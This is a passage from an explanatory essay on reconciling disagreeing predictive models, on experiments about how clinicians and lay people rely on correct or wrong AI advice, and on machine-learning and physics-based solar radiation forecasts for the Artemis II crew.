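The rounds must end because each one lowers a model's mean squared error by at least a fixed amount, and that error can't fall below zero. As long as at least α of the patients have conflicting estimates, one of the two groups contains at least α/2 of all patients, and one model is off by at least ε/2 there. Correcting that model lowers its mean squared error by at least (α/2) × (ε/2)², or αε²/8. Roth and colleagues round the shifts, which reduces the guaranteed improvement to αε²/16. With α at 0.05, ε at 0.2 and a starting error of 0.15 for each model, the program would need at most 2,400 rounds.

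In practice, Reconcile needs far fewer rounds. In *Reconciling Predictive Multiplicity in Practice*, Behzad, Casacuberta and colleagues (2025) ran it 4,517 times on pairs of models with similar accuracy whose estimates differed by more than 0.2 for at least 5% of people. It always finished within seven rounds. On new data, the conflicts nearly always disappeared completely, and the models' errors generally fell. The datasets covered subjects such as income, credit and crime, so these results don't show how well Reconcile works on medical records.

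### Agreement without truth

Roth and colleagues emphasise that their procedure guarantees that the models agree, but not that they are correct. Each correction reduces the error, but the corrections stop once the models agree, even if both are still wrong. If two models both give patients with asthma a low risk of dying from pneumonia, Reconcile leaves those predictions unchanged because they do not conflict.

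A few conflicts also remain. Roth and colleagues imagine a man called Kasey, who is among the 1% of people about whom the models still disagree, so he gains nothing from the models' agreement about everyone else. The researchers reply that there are few enough people like him that an organisation can refer their cases to a panel of experts, or use whichever prediction is more favourable to the person. This works only if the data represent the population. If a hospital's records contain few people from some group, conflicts about that group might look rare when they are not.

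The choice of ε also matters. Behzad and colleagues used 0.2, so the imagined patient's risks of 10% and 5% wouldn't count as a conflict, although the treatment threshold of 7.5% lies between them. They mention a 2024 extension that makes models agree on the best action as well as on the risk, which would address this problem directly.

### How many outcomes it takes

Reconcile needs outcomes that neither model saw in training. In the example, 400 patients are enough to show that the first model is wrong, because chance would rarely move the observed rate by more than about 4.5 percentage points. With 40 patients and 12 heart attacks, the margin would be about 14 points, and a shift of 0.20 could be badly wrong. An organisation that has seen only a handful of outcomes can't use the method.

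Roth and colleagues calculate how much data would guarantee that the method works on the wider population. The number of patients needed grows with 1/(α³ε²), apart from smaller factors. They call this remarkably small because it doesn't depend on how complicated the models are. But with α at 0.05 and ε at 0.2, their formula requires more than 50 million patients to guarantee with 95% confidence that large conflicts will affect no more than 10% of the population. Reducing ε to 0.04, which would catch the patient with predictions of 10% and 5%, multiplies that number by about 25. The formula covers the worst case, and Behzad and colleagues succeeded with much smaller datasets. A hospital should therefore test the corrected models on further patients instead of relying on the guarantee.

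A hospital that can't wait for outcomes can't know which model to trust more, so it could average the two estimates instead. In the example, the average is 0.225, which is much closer to the observed rate than the first model's 0.10 but further from it than the second model's 0.35.

### When treatment changes the outcome

Suppose doctors see the second model's average of 0.35 and treat all 400 patients, and that treatment prevents 60% of the heart attacks. Only 48 patients then have one, a rate of 0.12. The first model now appears almost right, and the second appears too high by 0.23. Reconcile would lower the second model's estimates until they averaged 0.12. Both models' estimates for these patients would then be fairly low, and if doctors stopped treating them, 72 more would have heart attacks.

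As with asthma and pneumonia, the corrected risks would be accurate only for patients who kept receiving the same care. Running the models silently before anyone acts on their predictions would avoid part of the problem, but doctors would still be treating the patients as they already did.

Behzad and colleagues offer a partial solution by applying Reconcile to estimates of a treatment's effect. The two models predict how much the treatment changes the risk for a particular kind of patient, and Reconcile corrects them where they disagree. Nobody can observe the same person both with and without treatment, so the method requires comparable treated and untreated patients of every kind. It also assumes that the records include everything that influenced both the choice of treatment and the outcome.

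### Corrections that nobody can read

Reconcile can improve an interpretable model but make it unreadable. In the example, the first model might be a points score that a nurse can add up by hand. After the correction, the nurse must also run the black box and add 0.20 if it gives a much higher risk than the score does. After several rounds, the calculation depends on a chain of such comparisons.

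Roth and colleagues see this freedom as an advantage. In their view, equally accurate models can disagree widely, with no obvious way to improve them, only because researchers restrict themselves to one form of model, such as short decision trees. A corrected model can take any form, so it can use improvements that the original form didn't allow. But a hospital that wants to be able to read the model has a reason to keep the restriction.

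The corrected score is also less useful as a check on the black box. Agreement between the two was originally at least weak evidence that an answer was right, but some of that agreement now comes from the correction program.

A hospital could keep the score readable by looking for what the 400 patients have in common instead of applying the correction automatically. If most of them had kidney disease, a doctor could add points for kidney disease to the score. Roth and colleagues propose something similar in their "contestable models", which come with a set of recorded outcomes. Anyone can name a group for which they think the model is wrong, and the program corrects the model if the group is large enough and the predictions for it are far enough from the recorded outcomes. The program adds a little random noise to its measurements so that people can reuse the same outcomes for many challenges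 without fitting the model to chance patterns. A doctor worried about pregnant patients could test whether the model is wrong for them without first finding a second model.

### Reconciling many models

Reconcile compares two models at a time. To combine a larger set, Behzad and colleagues reconcile two, keep one of the results, reconcile it with a third, and so on. The order affects the final squared error, which on census data was 0.155 for one order and 0.146 for another. This method was more accurate than a majority vote, but plain averaging did better on a task with continuous predictions.

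They also prove that if one model is accurate for a minority group, the reconciled models should be too, provided the group makes up at least √(4ε + 3α) of the population. With their own settings of ε = 0.2 and α = 0.05, that minimum is 97%, so the theorem doesn't cover any actual minority. Covering a group that makes up 20% of the population would require setting both to about 0.005. The reconciled models may still be accurate for smaller groups in practice, but a hospital would have to check each group separately.

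*Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (Haghighat, Anahideh and Rudin, 2026) combines three methods for making a collection of accurate models agree. The first is a version of Reconcile that starts with the pair of models that disagree most and checks each correction against held-out outcomes. Across several datasets, it often reduced disagreement almost to zero. The other two methods are meant to help with errors that produce no disagreement because the models share them.

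One of these algorithms finds records whose outcome contradicts what nearly all the models predict, and changes the outcome. This makes sense if the record contains a typing error, but in medicine it could erase the most important cases. If the pneumonia records had included someone with asthma who stayed at home and died, the models might all have predicted survival, and the algorithm would have changed the recorded death to survival.

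The other method finds past patients who resemble a new one. If a model's estimates for them were mostly too high or mostly too low, the method shifts the new patient's estimate by the average error in that direction, unless this would increase the squared error among the past patients. Suppose the model gave a new patient and ten similar past patients a 30% risk of death, and one of the ten died. The estimate was too high for the nine survivors, so the method subtracts 0.30 and gives the new patient a risk of zero. This lowers the squared error from 0.13 to 0.10, so the method keeps the change even though one patient in ten died. Reconcile averages all ten errors, so it would lower the risk to 10%, with a squared error of 0.09. The other method works well for yes/no answers but can produce dangerous estimates of risk.

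To make the reconciled predictions readable, Haghighat and colleagues also suggest training one interpretable model to reproduce them. This resembles a post hoc explanation, but if doctors use the new model to make the decision, they can read the computation behind its prediction. The new model won't match the reconciled predictions perfectly, so the hospital has to test it against patient outcomes, not the other models' predictions. If it is accurate enough, the hospital can use it without the black box.

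## How doctors and lay people respond to conflicting or wrong advice

If a hospital runs two models without an algorithm to settle their disagreements, a doctor has to settle them. At the imaginary hospital, the doctor does better than always following the black box only if he or she picks the right model more than 71% of the time. Experiments with doctors and lay people suggest that this is hard.

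Researchers call accepting a model's wrong advice over-reliance and rejecting its correct advice under-reliance. Anything that makes people more suspicious of a model is likely to reduce over-reliance and increase under-reliance, so a study has to measure both to show that people are deciding better. The survey of 154 people about companion rules measured neither, because it asked people which model they would use but didn't check whether they chose correctly.

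### Noticing a mistake in a readable model

One argument for interpretable models is that people who can read a calculation will notice when it goes wrong. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested this in four online experiments with 3,800 Americans. Participants estimated the prices of New York flats with help from a model. Some could see how the model multiplied each input by a weight and added up the results, while others saw only its prediction. The predictions were almost always the same, so any difference in behaviour came from how the researchers presented the model.

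The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, no matter how few bedrooms a flat had. The last flat in the first experiment was an invented one with one bedroom and three bathrooms, so the two extra bathrooms added $700,000 to its predicted price. Participants who could see the weights could have spotted the problem, yet they stayed closer to the inflated price than participants who were shown the model as a black box.

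Participants who saw a readable model with only two inputs understood it well enough to guess its predictions better than the other participants could. But on ordinary flats they followed it no more closely than others followed a black box with eight inputs, although following it would have helped them. People with a model made better estimates for these flats than people without one, but worse estimates than the model alone.

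A second experiment, with prices cut to a tenth, had the same result. In a third, participants wrote down their own estimates before they saw the model, and the readable model no longer made them worse at correcting its mistakes. In the fourth, some participants saw a red message saying that the flat had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Their estimates improved, and seeing the weights no longer made a significant difference. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that the weights overloaded people with information and distracted them from the flat itself.

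A disagreement between two models might work like the red message, because it prompts a doctor to look again at a particular patient. But the message identified the problem, which a disagreement doesn't do, and it appeared only on flats that the model had badly overpriced. When two models disagree, the black box may be right.

These experiments are weaker evidence about checking a model before anyone uses it. The participants were lay people who spent a few minutes with one simple model, whereas the doctors who objected to the asthma rule had medical knowledge and time to think. The researchers found the flaw in the flat-price model by reading its weights, so they knew what kind of flat to invent. Readable weights can therefore help an expert find a fault even if they don't help a busy user notice its effects.

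### Clinicians who get wrong advice

Medical training gives clinicians another way to catch a model's mistakes, but it often isn't enough. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) gave hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure, and asked them to decide whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. According to *The Hospitalist*, 226 clinicians saw the AI's predictions with explanations and 231 saw the predictions alone.

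According to Patient Safety Learning's summary of the same title (2023), a standard model with explanations raised the clinicians' accuracy by 4.4 percentage points, while a systematically biased model lowered it by 11.3 points. Adding explanations to the biased model did not restore the lost accuracy. The explanations were post hoc images, so the study doesn't show how clinicians would have responded to a points score they could add up themselves. Better explanations might also have worked. In Michigan Medicine's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, Jabbour says there is still a lot to do before such tools can explain a model's decisions in a way clinicians understand.

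Image explanations such as heatmaps may add little even when the AI's predictions help. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a review, describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% without AI, 87.7% with its predictions and 88.5% with both predictions and heatmaps. The additional gain from heatmaps was not statistically significant. Heatmaps did help the radiologists in the lung study that Hatherley and colleagues cite, so the effect probably depends on the task.

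Experience protects doctors only partly against wrong advice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, reports an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated how suspicious 50 mammograms looked. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, which the radiologists believed was from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. The most experienced rated 82.3% and 45.5% correctly. Accuracy might drop less in a hospital, because users might not trust a product for long if it was wrong 30% of the time.

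Wrong advice can also make doctors more confident. In *Attitudes towards Trusting Artificial Intelligence Insights*, a pilot study, general practitioners diagnosed skin lesions before and after they saw an AI's answer. When the AI was wrong, their rate of correct diagnoses fell by 24 points, but their confidence in their decisions rose by 5.7 points. A hospital therefore can't rely on a rule that doctors should reconsider the AI's advice only when they feel unsure.

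Training people to use AI doesn't seem to stop them from doing worse when its advice is wrong. In a trial by Qazi and colleagues, 44 physicians with such training scored 84.9% with accurate advice and 73.3% with flawed advice. The 11.6-point gap combines any benefit from accurate advice with any harm from flawed advice, so it doesn't show how the physicians would have done alone.

Another experiment, on choosing antidepressants, did include cases without advice. According to *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections*, clinicians' accuracy was 35.7% without a recommendation, 38.4% with a correct one and 29.9% with an incorrect one. Only the drop in accuracy with incorrect recommendations was statistically significant.

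Doctors can fail to benefit from good advice too. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites a randomised study in which access to the language model GPT-4 did not significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning, although the model did well by itself. The physicians may have rejected correct answers, or they may not have asked the questions that would have produced them.

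In each of these studies, clinicians got advice from only one AI. A second model could have alerted the radiologists to some of the 12 wrong suggestions by disagreeing with them, as long as it didn't make the same mistakes.

### Learning from patients' recoveries

A doctor who works with an AI for months might learn when to trust it. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested a very short version of this with 223 physicians. Each physician treated 60 fictitious patients for an invented disease. An AI had labelled half the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and the other half as having low sensitivity. The physician decided whether to give each patient the drug, then immediately saw whether the patient recovered.

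The patients' labels were unrelated to whether they recovered. In the first experiment, with 105 physicians, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. In the second, with 118 physicians, 70% recovered with or without the drug, so it had no effect. At the end, the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100.

| Drug | Treated, high label | Treated, low label | Rating, high label | Rating, low label | Correct rating |
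|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective | 89% | 56% | 69.5 | 51.0 | 50 |
| Useless | 78% | 37% | 67.6 | 47.2 | 0 |

In the first experiment, the physicians' average rating for patients with the low label was almost exactly right, but they withheld the drug from 44% of these patients, or about 13 of the 30. About seven of those 13 did not recover but would have with the drug. In the second experiment, the physicians believed the labels and also believed that a useless drug worked.

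The physicians' choices made the first set of labels look accurate. They treated more of the patients with the high label, so on average about 19 of those 30 would have recovered, compared with about 14 of the others. A physician who counted recoveries without separating treated from untreated patients would have thought the AI was right. The physicians also left only about three patients with the high label untreated, too few to show what happens without the drug.

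This excuse is weaker for the second experiment. On average, the physicians left 19 patients with the low label untreated, and about 13 of them recovered anyway. That should have raised doubts about the drug, yet the physicians gave it an average rating of 47.2 for this group.

The physicians may have had good reasons to defer to the AI. They knew nothing else about the disease or the patients, and nobody had told them whether the AI had passed any tests. Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that following an established system can be sensible when a doctor has so little information. Every physician saw the labels, so the experiments can't show how well they would have judged the drug without the labels.

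A doctor who settles disagreements between two models faces a similar difficulty, because after treating a patient, the doctor cannot know what would have happened otherwise. Even after hundreds of patients, the doctor could be badly wrong about which model is usually right.

### Two models that disagree about hotel reviews

*Dissenting Explanations* (Reingold, Shen and Talati, 2023) came closer to testing a model pair. In the study, 178 people decided whether each of 20 hotel reviews was genuine or written by someone who had never stayed there. The main advice came from a linear model, which adds up a weight for each word, and a neural network gave the dissenting opinion. The linear model was more accurate, the reverse of the usual order. It classified about 87% of reviews in general correctly, compared with about 79% for the network.

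The researchers picked 20 reviews on which the two models disagreed. The linear model was right about 12 of them and the network about the other eight. One group saw only the linear model's answers. A second also saw highlighted words that supported each answer. A third saw the network's opposing answer as well, with its own highlighted words, and a fourth saw the linear model's evidence both for and against its answer.

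People who saw both models accepted wrong advice from the linear model less often than people who saw one model with its supporting words. They also accepted wrong advice less often than people who saw one model's evidence on both sides, so having more to read can't fully explain the difference. An opposing answer from a second model seems to make people doubt the first more than mixed evidence from one model does.

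But the group with two models was not significantly more accurate than the others. If people accept less wrong advice and their accuracy stays the same, they must also be rejecting more correct advice. For example, if they accepted wrong advice 15 percentage points less often, they would get 1.2 more reviews right among the eight on which the linear model was wrong. Their accuracy would stay the same only if they also rejected correct advice on 1.2 more of the other 12 reviews, an increase of 10 points. Reingold and colleagues didn't report wrong rejections separately, and their study could have been too small to detect a slight improvement in accuracy.

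This experiment doesn't show how people use a readable model either, because participants never saw the linear model's weights. A post hoc method chose the highlighted words for both models.

### How well people settle disagreements

*Does More Advice Help?* (Lu, Wang and Yin, 2024) measured how often people wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected an AI's advice. In the first experiment, 428 people decided whether 20 film reviews were positive or negative. Everyone received advice from an AI that was correct on 15 of the 20 reviews. Three of the four groups also saw another person's answer to each review. The researchers had chosen these second opinions from people who agreed with the AI on about 77%, 50% or 30% of the reviews.

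In all three groups, second opinions led people to accept wrong AI advice less often but reject correct advice more often. Accuracy did not change significantly. A second opinion that disagreed with the AI made people follow the AI less, whether or not the AI was right, but one that agreed did not make them follow it more.

In Lu and colleagues' statistical model, a typical participant without a second opinion followed the AI about 87% of the time when it was right and 79% when it was wrong. When a person from the 77% group disagreed with the AI, these figures fell to about 67% and 55%. The disagreement lowered trust in correct advice almost as much as in wrong advice.

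The same model, together with the published rates of agreement, allows a rough estimate of how often participants settled a disagreement correctly:

| Agreement with the AI | Accuracy of second opinion | Disagreements in which AI was right | Disagreements participants settled correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 77% | 72% | 57% | 58% |
| 50% | 52% | 73% | 64% |
| 30% | 42% | 74% | 67% |

Participants did better than chance in all three groups, but in two of them, always following the AI would have been better. In those two groups, the AI was right in about as many disagreements as the black box at the imaginary hospital. The estimates treat every participant and review as typical, so the one-point difference in the first row is not meaningful.

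Suppose doctors at the imaginary hospital followed the black box whenever the models agreed, and otherwise behaved like the participants in the first row. The models disagree on 120 patients. The doctors would overrule the black box for about 28 of the 85 patients it was right about and about 16 of the 35 it was wrong about. They would get 888 answers right, compared with 900 for the black box alone.

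Doctors may well do better than that, because they can examine the patient or repeat a test, while the participants had only the review and two unexplained answers. Most of the second opinions were also poor, and those in the last row were wrong more often than right. Lu and colleagues suggest giving people the reasons for a second opinion and telling them when each source tends to be wrong. An interpretable model can show the reasons for its answer, so it might be a more useful second opinion than another person's unexplained answer, but the experiment didn't test this.

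In a second experiment, some of the 516 participants were told that the second opinion came from another AI, which made no significant difference to how they used it. Two of the four groups with second opinions were significantly less accurate than the group without them. The answers attributed to the AI were the same human answers as before, so the experiment tested only the effect of the label and doesn't show how people would cope with a real second model's mistakes.

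### When extra suspicion helps

Whether a second opinion improves decisions depends on how accurate the first adviser is. Let B be the accuracy of the black box, w the share of its wrong advice that a person accepts, and r the share of its correct advice that the person rejects. On a yes/no question, the person's accuracy is

B(1 − r) + (1 − B)(1 − w)

A second opinion raises this only if

(1 − B) × (fall in w) > B × (rise in r)

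In Lu and colleagues' first experiment, second opinions from the 77% group lowered wrong acceptances (w) by about 12 percentage points and raised wrong rejections (r) by about six. The AI was right 75% of the time, so these shifts amount to a 1.6-point loss in accuracy, which the study could not distinguish from no change. If the same shifts occurred with a less accurate AI, second opinions would improve people's accuracy once the AI's accuracy (B) fell below about 66%. With a black box that is right 90% of the time, they would improve accuracy only if w fell by more than nine times as much as r rose.

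However, accuracy is not always the right measure. Missing a blocked artery can do far more harm than a false alarm. A second opinion could therefore be worth having if it made doctors reject more of the ECG network's negative results, even if their overall accuracy fell, but it could be dangerous if it made them reject positive results.

### Second opinions on request

One way to limit wrong rejections might be to show the second opinion only to people who ask for it. Lu and colleagues tried this in a third experiment with 336 people. Only about a third of those given the option ever used it. Among everyone who had the option, wrong rejections still rose, and wrong acceptances did not fall significantly. Most of these people never saw a second opinion, so the offer itself may have made them suspicious of the AI.

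The results looked better for the 31 people who asked for a second opinion at least once and got opinions that usually agreed with the AI. They accepted 47% of the AI's wrong answers, compared with 61% for a matched group of similar people who couldn't ask, and did not reject significantly more correct ones. But this was an exploratory analysis of a small group, and people who choose to ask may differ from others in ways the matching missed. When the second opinions usually disagreed with the AI, rejections of its correct answers also rose among those who asked.

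Those 31 people also had only a weak sense of when they needed help, asking for a second opinion on 51% of the reviews that the AI got wrong and 47% of those it got right. A doctor who trusts a wrong prediction has little reason to ask for a second opinion. An automatic alert when two models disagree would reach that doctor, but it would also interrupt doctors whose black-box model was right.

### Two models and real patients

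The clinicians in these experiments used one AI at a time and worked on written cases, stored images or an invented disease. The people who received conflicting advice were judging hotel and film reviews. No clinician saw an interpretable model and a black-box model side by side for real patients.

A hospital could fill this gap by randomly assigning doctors to see either the black box alone or both models. The trial should report how often doctors overruled the black box when it was right and how often when it was wrong, because overall accuracy combines the two. At the imaginary hospital, the black box was wrong for 35 of the patients on whom the models disagreed and right for the other 85. Doctors who corrected 20 of those errors would improve on the black box only if they wrongly overruled it for fewer than 20 of the 85.

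## Radiation forecasts for the Artemis II crew

When Artemis II left for the Moon in April 2026 with four astronauts aboard, NASA was testing two new forecasts of solar storms, one from a machine-learning model and one from a physics-based simulation. The signal for the crew to take shelter, however, was to come from radiation sensors inside the spacecraft, so NASA's radiation specialists did not have to choose which of their many forecasts to trust.

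### Protons from the sun

Shock waves from solar flares and eruptions can accelerate protons to nearly the speed of light. These protons can reach Earth within minutes, according to University of Michigan Engineering's *Providing the Artemis mission with solar radiation forecasts*. Earth's magnetic field deflects many of them, but most of the route to the Moon lies outside that field. The protons can break strands of DNA and so increase an astronaut's risk of cancer. Only the most severe 5% of storms could cause nausea, and the shielding of Orion, the crew's spacecraft, should keep doses well below the level that would do so.

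In *Simulated Real-Time Testing of the Prototype Implementation of the SOFIE Model*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) explain the two thresholds that American forecasters use for alerts. Both are in particle flux units (pfu), the number of protons that cross a square centimetre each second from a standard-sized patch of sky. More than 10 pfu of protons with energies above 10 million electronvolts (MeV) could harm an astronaut outside the spacecraft. More than 1 pfu of protons above 100 MeV may raise exposure even behind a spacecraft's shielding.

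If radiation inside Orion gets too high, the crew takes equipment out of the storage bays and fastens it along parts of the cabin to put more material between themselves and the protons. According to *Tools Used in Space Radiation Operations* (Whitman, Quinn and colleagues, 2023), they can do this within 30 minutes and then carry on with their work.

### One forecast before an eruption and one after

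Whitman and colleagues list three things that mission controllers want to know: whether a storm will occur, how intense it will be and when it will end. Michigan's machine-learning model addresses only the first. It uses satellite images of the sun to estimate the chance of dangerous radiation up to 24 hours ahead.

The physics-based model, SOFIE, estimates when protons will arrive, how many there will be and how long the danger will last. It can't start until the sun has erupted, so its forecasts rarely contradict the learned model's directly. If the learned model gives a 20% chance of a storm and SOFIE predicts a severe one after an eruption the next morning, both forecasts may have been reasonable when they were made. This would also make it hard to calculate a disagreement rate.

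University of Michigan Engineering doesn't name the learned model. *Solar Energetic Particle Forecasting with Multi-Task Deep Learning* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes SEPNET, a Michigan neural network that makes the same kind of forecast. Its inputs are summaries of the past 24 hours, such as the strongest flare and the average magnetic field in the sun's active regions. SEPNET did better than logistic regression and three other standard methods that the researchers trained on the same kinds of measurements.

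This is a fairer test of the black box than the comparison between eCART and NEWS, because SEPNET had no extra inputs. But it covered only 33 storms, and SEPNET's designers ran it. They also trained the models on days next to the test days, when the sun may have looked much the same, which could favour a model flexible enough to memorise examples. The choice of inputs also mattered a great deal. Some models that used only data on flares and eruptions, without magnetic measurements, did worse than guessing.

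### How much of SOFIE a person can check

SOFIE works in four steps:

1. It uses a map of the magnetic field on the sun's surface to simulate the solar wind, the gas that constantly streams away from the sun.
2. After an eruption, analysts supply its location and speed.
3. The program inserts a twisted bundle of magnetic field and gas at that location and simulates its journey outwards.
4. It calculates how the shock wave accelerates protons and how they travel along magnetic field lines to Earth.

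*Operational Testing of the CLEAR Space Weather Center of Excellence’s SEP Prediction* (Koban, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes the system as fully automatic, but University of Michigan Engineering says that NASA staff must upload the speed of each eruption. Both can be true if "automatic" means that the program starts by itself once the speed is in NASA's database.

Physicists know SOFIE's equations and can check its intermediate results. They can compare the simulated eruption with a spacecraft's photograph of the real one, or the simulated solar wind with measurements near Earth. This can reveal errors that don't show in the final forecast. In a simulation of a September 2017 storm, the predicted proton levels closely matched the measured ones, but the simulated eruption missed Earth. The real eruption's shock wave reached Earth two days later. A neural network that gives only a probability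 doesn't produce a simulated eruption that physicists could check.

Like AsymMirai, though, SOFIE is only partly interpretable, because nobody can follow the whole calculation. While the eruption is close to the sun, the program advances in steps of about a tenth of a second, and it needs a supercomputer to compute them in time.

People also have to choose some of the numbers used with known equations, such as the injection factor, which determines how many particles enter the simulated shock wave. Liu and colleagues used the default of 1 for the 2017 storm but 10 for a storm in November 2001, because 10 matched the measurements better. Forecasters wouldn't have those measurements when a storm begins.

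If the predicted flux is proportional to this factor, the default would have cut the first peak of the 2001 forecast from about 2,100 pfu to 210. Both are far above the alert threshold of 10 pfu, so SOFIE would still have predicted a dangerous storm but badly underestimated its severity, which is one of the main things SOFIE is supposed to add to the learned model's forecast. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that real forecasts need a better way to set the factor.

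### The rehearsal in May 2025

NASA and the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) rehearsed for Artemis II by replaying these two storms as if they were happening live. Neither storm would have made the astronauts acutely ill inside Orion, but both would have required them to build the shelter.

SOFIE ran on 1,000 processor cores and needed about 13 hours to produce a four-day forecast for the 2017 storm. The team had four to six hours for each storm, so it saw only the first part of the forecast during the exercise. Forecasters and radiation specialists suggested a coarser grid for the region near the sun, where the calculation is slowest. With this change, SOFIE finished the four-day forecast for the 2001 storm in just under five hours.

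The table compares that faster forecast with measurements of protons above 10 MeV.

| | Measured | Forecast | When the forecast was ready |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert threshold crossed | 17:05, 4 November | 17:11, 4 November | 12 minutes too late |
| First peak | 2,804 pfu | 2,126 pfu | 10 hours ahead |
| Second peak, as the shock wave neared Earth | 27,149 pfu | 4,535 pfu | 31 hours ahead |

SOFIE's predicted time for crossing the threshold was only six minutes off, but the forecast arrived after the event. A faster computer wouldn't have solved this, because SOFIE couldn't start until analysts had estimated the eruption's speed from three photographs, about an hour after the flare began. Protons above 100 MeV had crossed their threshold after 36 minutes and those above 10 MeV after 56, so the radiation was already dangerous by then. For Artemis II, the team asked NASA to reserve 3,000 processors,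 which could shorten the simulation but not the wait for photographs.

SOFIE was more useful for predicting the rest of the storm. It gave a good estimate of the first peak many hours ahead. It also predicted the second, larger peak, but about seven hours too early and at a sixth of its measured size. Liu and colleagues say that the simulation captured the storm's main characteristics. That is fair for the storm's general course, but the simulation would have misled a crew deciding how long to stay in the shelter about the timing and severity of the worst period.

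The original, finer grid took 21 hours and came closer, with a second peak of 7,021 pfu. Liu and colleagues recommend running both versions, using the fast one for about the first five hours and the detailed one after that. Because the two versions are useful at different times, operators can decide in advance which to follow.

### Detections and false alarms

A forecast that predicted a storm every day would never miss one, so forecasters have to count false alarms as well as detections. The probability of detection, which doctors call sensitivity, is the share of storms that a model predicts. The false-alarm rate is the share of quiet periods in which the model predicts a storm. It is easily confused with the false-alarm ratio, which is the share of the model's alarms that are false.

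Kasapis, Hosseinzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Review of Machine Learning Models for Solar Energetic Particle Prediction*, list a probability of detection of 0.64 for SEPNET and a true skill score of 0.43. The true skill score is

probability of detection − false-alarm rate

so SEPNET's false-alarm rate was 0.21. In a test with 33 storms and 30 quiet periods, these figures mean that it would predict about 21 of the storms and raise false alarms in about six of the quiet periods. Its false-alarm ratio would be 6 out of 27, or roughly the 23% that the review reports.

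A much larger share of SEPNET's alarms would be false in daily use than in the test, because storms are rare. Yu and colleagues counted 267 storms above the 10 MeV alert threshold between February 1986 and September 2025, or about one every 54 days. At that rate, a model with SEPNET's detection and false-alarm rates would correctly predict about 12 storms and raise about 206 false alarms over 1,000 days, so around 95% of its alarms would be false. This estimate is probably too high, since most of the quiet periods in the test included strong flares and were harder to predict than ordinary days. But Yu and colleagues still consider false alarms a weakness. In a live trial in autumn 2025, SEPNET gave warnings for a stormy period from 10 to 14 November, but it had also predicted a high risk around 1 November, when no storm occurred.

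### Simple and complex learned models

Kasapis and colleagues compared 24 learned models, with reported sizes from 2 parameters to 286 million. The table shows six of them. The false-alarm rates come from subtracting each model's true skill score from its probability of detection.

| Model | Adjustable numbers | Storms detected | False-alarm rate | False-alarm ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AA, a random forest | 8 | 76% | 1% | 34% |
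| MS-SEP, a random forest | 52 | 85% | 7% | 31% |
| SEP-C, a neural network | 780 | 92% | 1% | 88% |
| SEPNET, a neural network | 130,000 | 64% | 21% | 23% |
| BiLSTM-SEP, a neural network | 333,699 | 62% | 9% | Not given |
| MEMPSEP, a neural network | 6,092,617 | 83% | 20% | Not given |

The smaller models appear to do better, but Kasapis and colleagues warn that such scores are not directly comparable. After a flare or an eruption, AA and MS-SEP predict whether it will cause a storm, while SEPNET has to make its prediction beforehand. Forecast periods and definitions of a storm also vary. MS-SEP forecasts five hours ahead and AA 24 hours ahead, and four of the 24 models count only storms with protons above 100 MeV.

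Comparing models on a single column can be misleading. SEP-C's false-alarm ratio is nearly four times SEPNET's, although SEP-C raised false alarms in a much smaller share of quiet periods. The figures imply that storms made up well under 1% of the cases in SEP-C's test, so even a low false-alarm rate produced far more false alarms than correct alarms. The review also seems to confuse the ratio and the rate in places. It labels the 34% for AA and the 31% for MS-SEP as false-alarm rates, but they are too high to be rates given the models' skill scores, and are probably ratios.

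The number of adjustable parts is also a poor measure of whether people can read a model. The developers reported their own counts, and a count of eight doesn't make a random forest readable. ESPERTA, a logistic regression with a count of 12, is a better example of a readable model. It detected 88% of storms in its own test but, like AA and MS-SEP, makes predictions only after a flare.

Kasapis and colleagues found no clear link between complexity and performance, and thought that the quality and variety of the data mattered more. They still recommend building larger models and training them on more data, partly because this has worked in other fields. That could help if new spacecraft provide much richer measurements. But only a few hundred solar storms have been recorded, whereas language models learn from vast amounts of text.

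### Many forecasts on one screen

NASA's Solar Energetic Particle (SEP) Scoreboards are web pages that show forecasts from many models side by side. One page shows the probability of a storm, another the predicted intensity, and a third which models predict an "all clear". The all-clear page also includes human forecasts from NOAA and current satellite measurements of protons (*SEP Scoreboards*, 2022). The measurements let an operator see at once whether a model's all-clear forecast has already proved wrong.

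According to *SEP Scoreboard* (Mays, 2020), NASA chose models that could run in real time, had prompt access to their input data and had some record of performance. NASA didn't require them to be interpretable. *Operational Implementation of Real-Time SEP Forecasting* (Zhao, Gombosi and colleagues, 2026) does list interpretability among the practical demands on forecasts used for flight decisions, along with speed, reliability and clear communication of uncertainty.

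Even if nearly all the models on the screen predict an all clear, they may share an error. Several of them rely on the same NASA analysts for the speed of an eruption, so one bad measurement could make all of those forecasts wrong. The models may also miss the same storms. Kasapis and colleagues cite research in which about a quarter of the significant storms near Earth came from eruptions beyond the sun's western edge. Satellites near Earth can't image these regions properly, so a model that relies on their images may miss the warning signs however it works.

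An international team set up a shared test, SEPVAL, to measure the models' performance. According to ISWAT's *SEP Validation*, the aims are to agree on performance measures and set a standard for future models. Early rounds used 10 past storms and then 14 quiet periods. The current version uses the 33 storms and 30 quiet periods on which Yu and colleagues tested SEPNET. All 63 periods involved fast eruptions and strong flares, so a model can't score well just by detecting that the sun is active.

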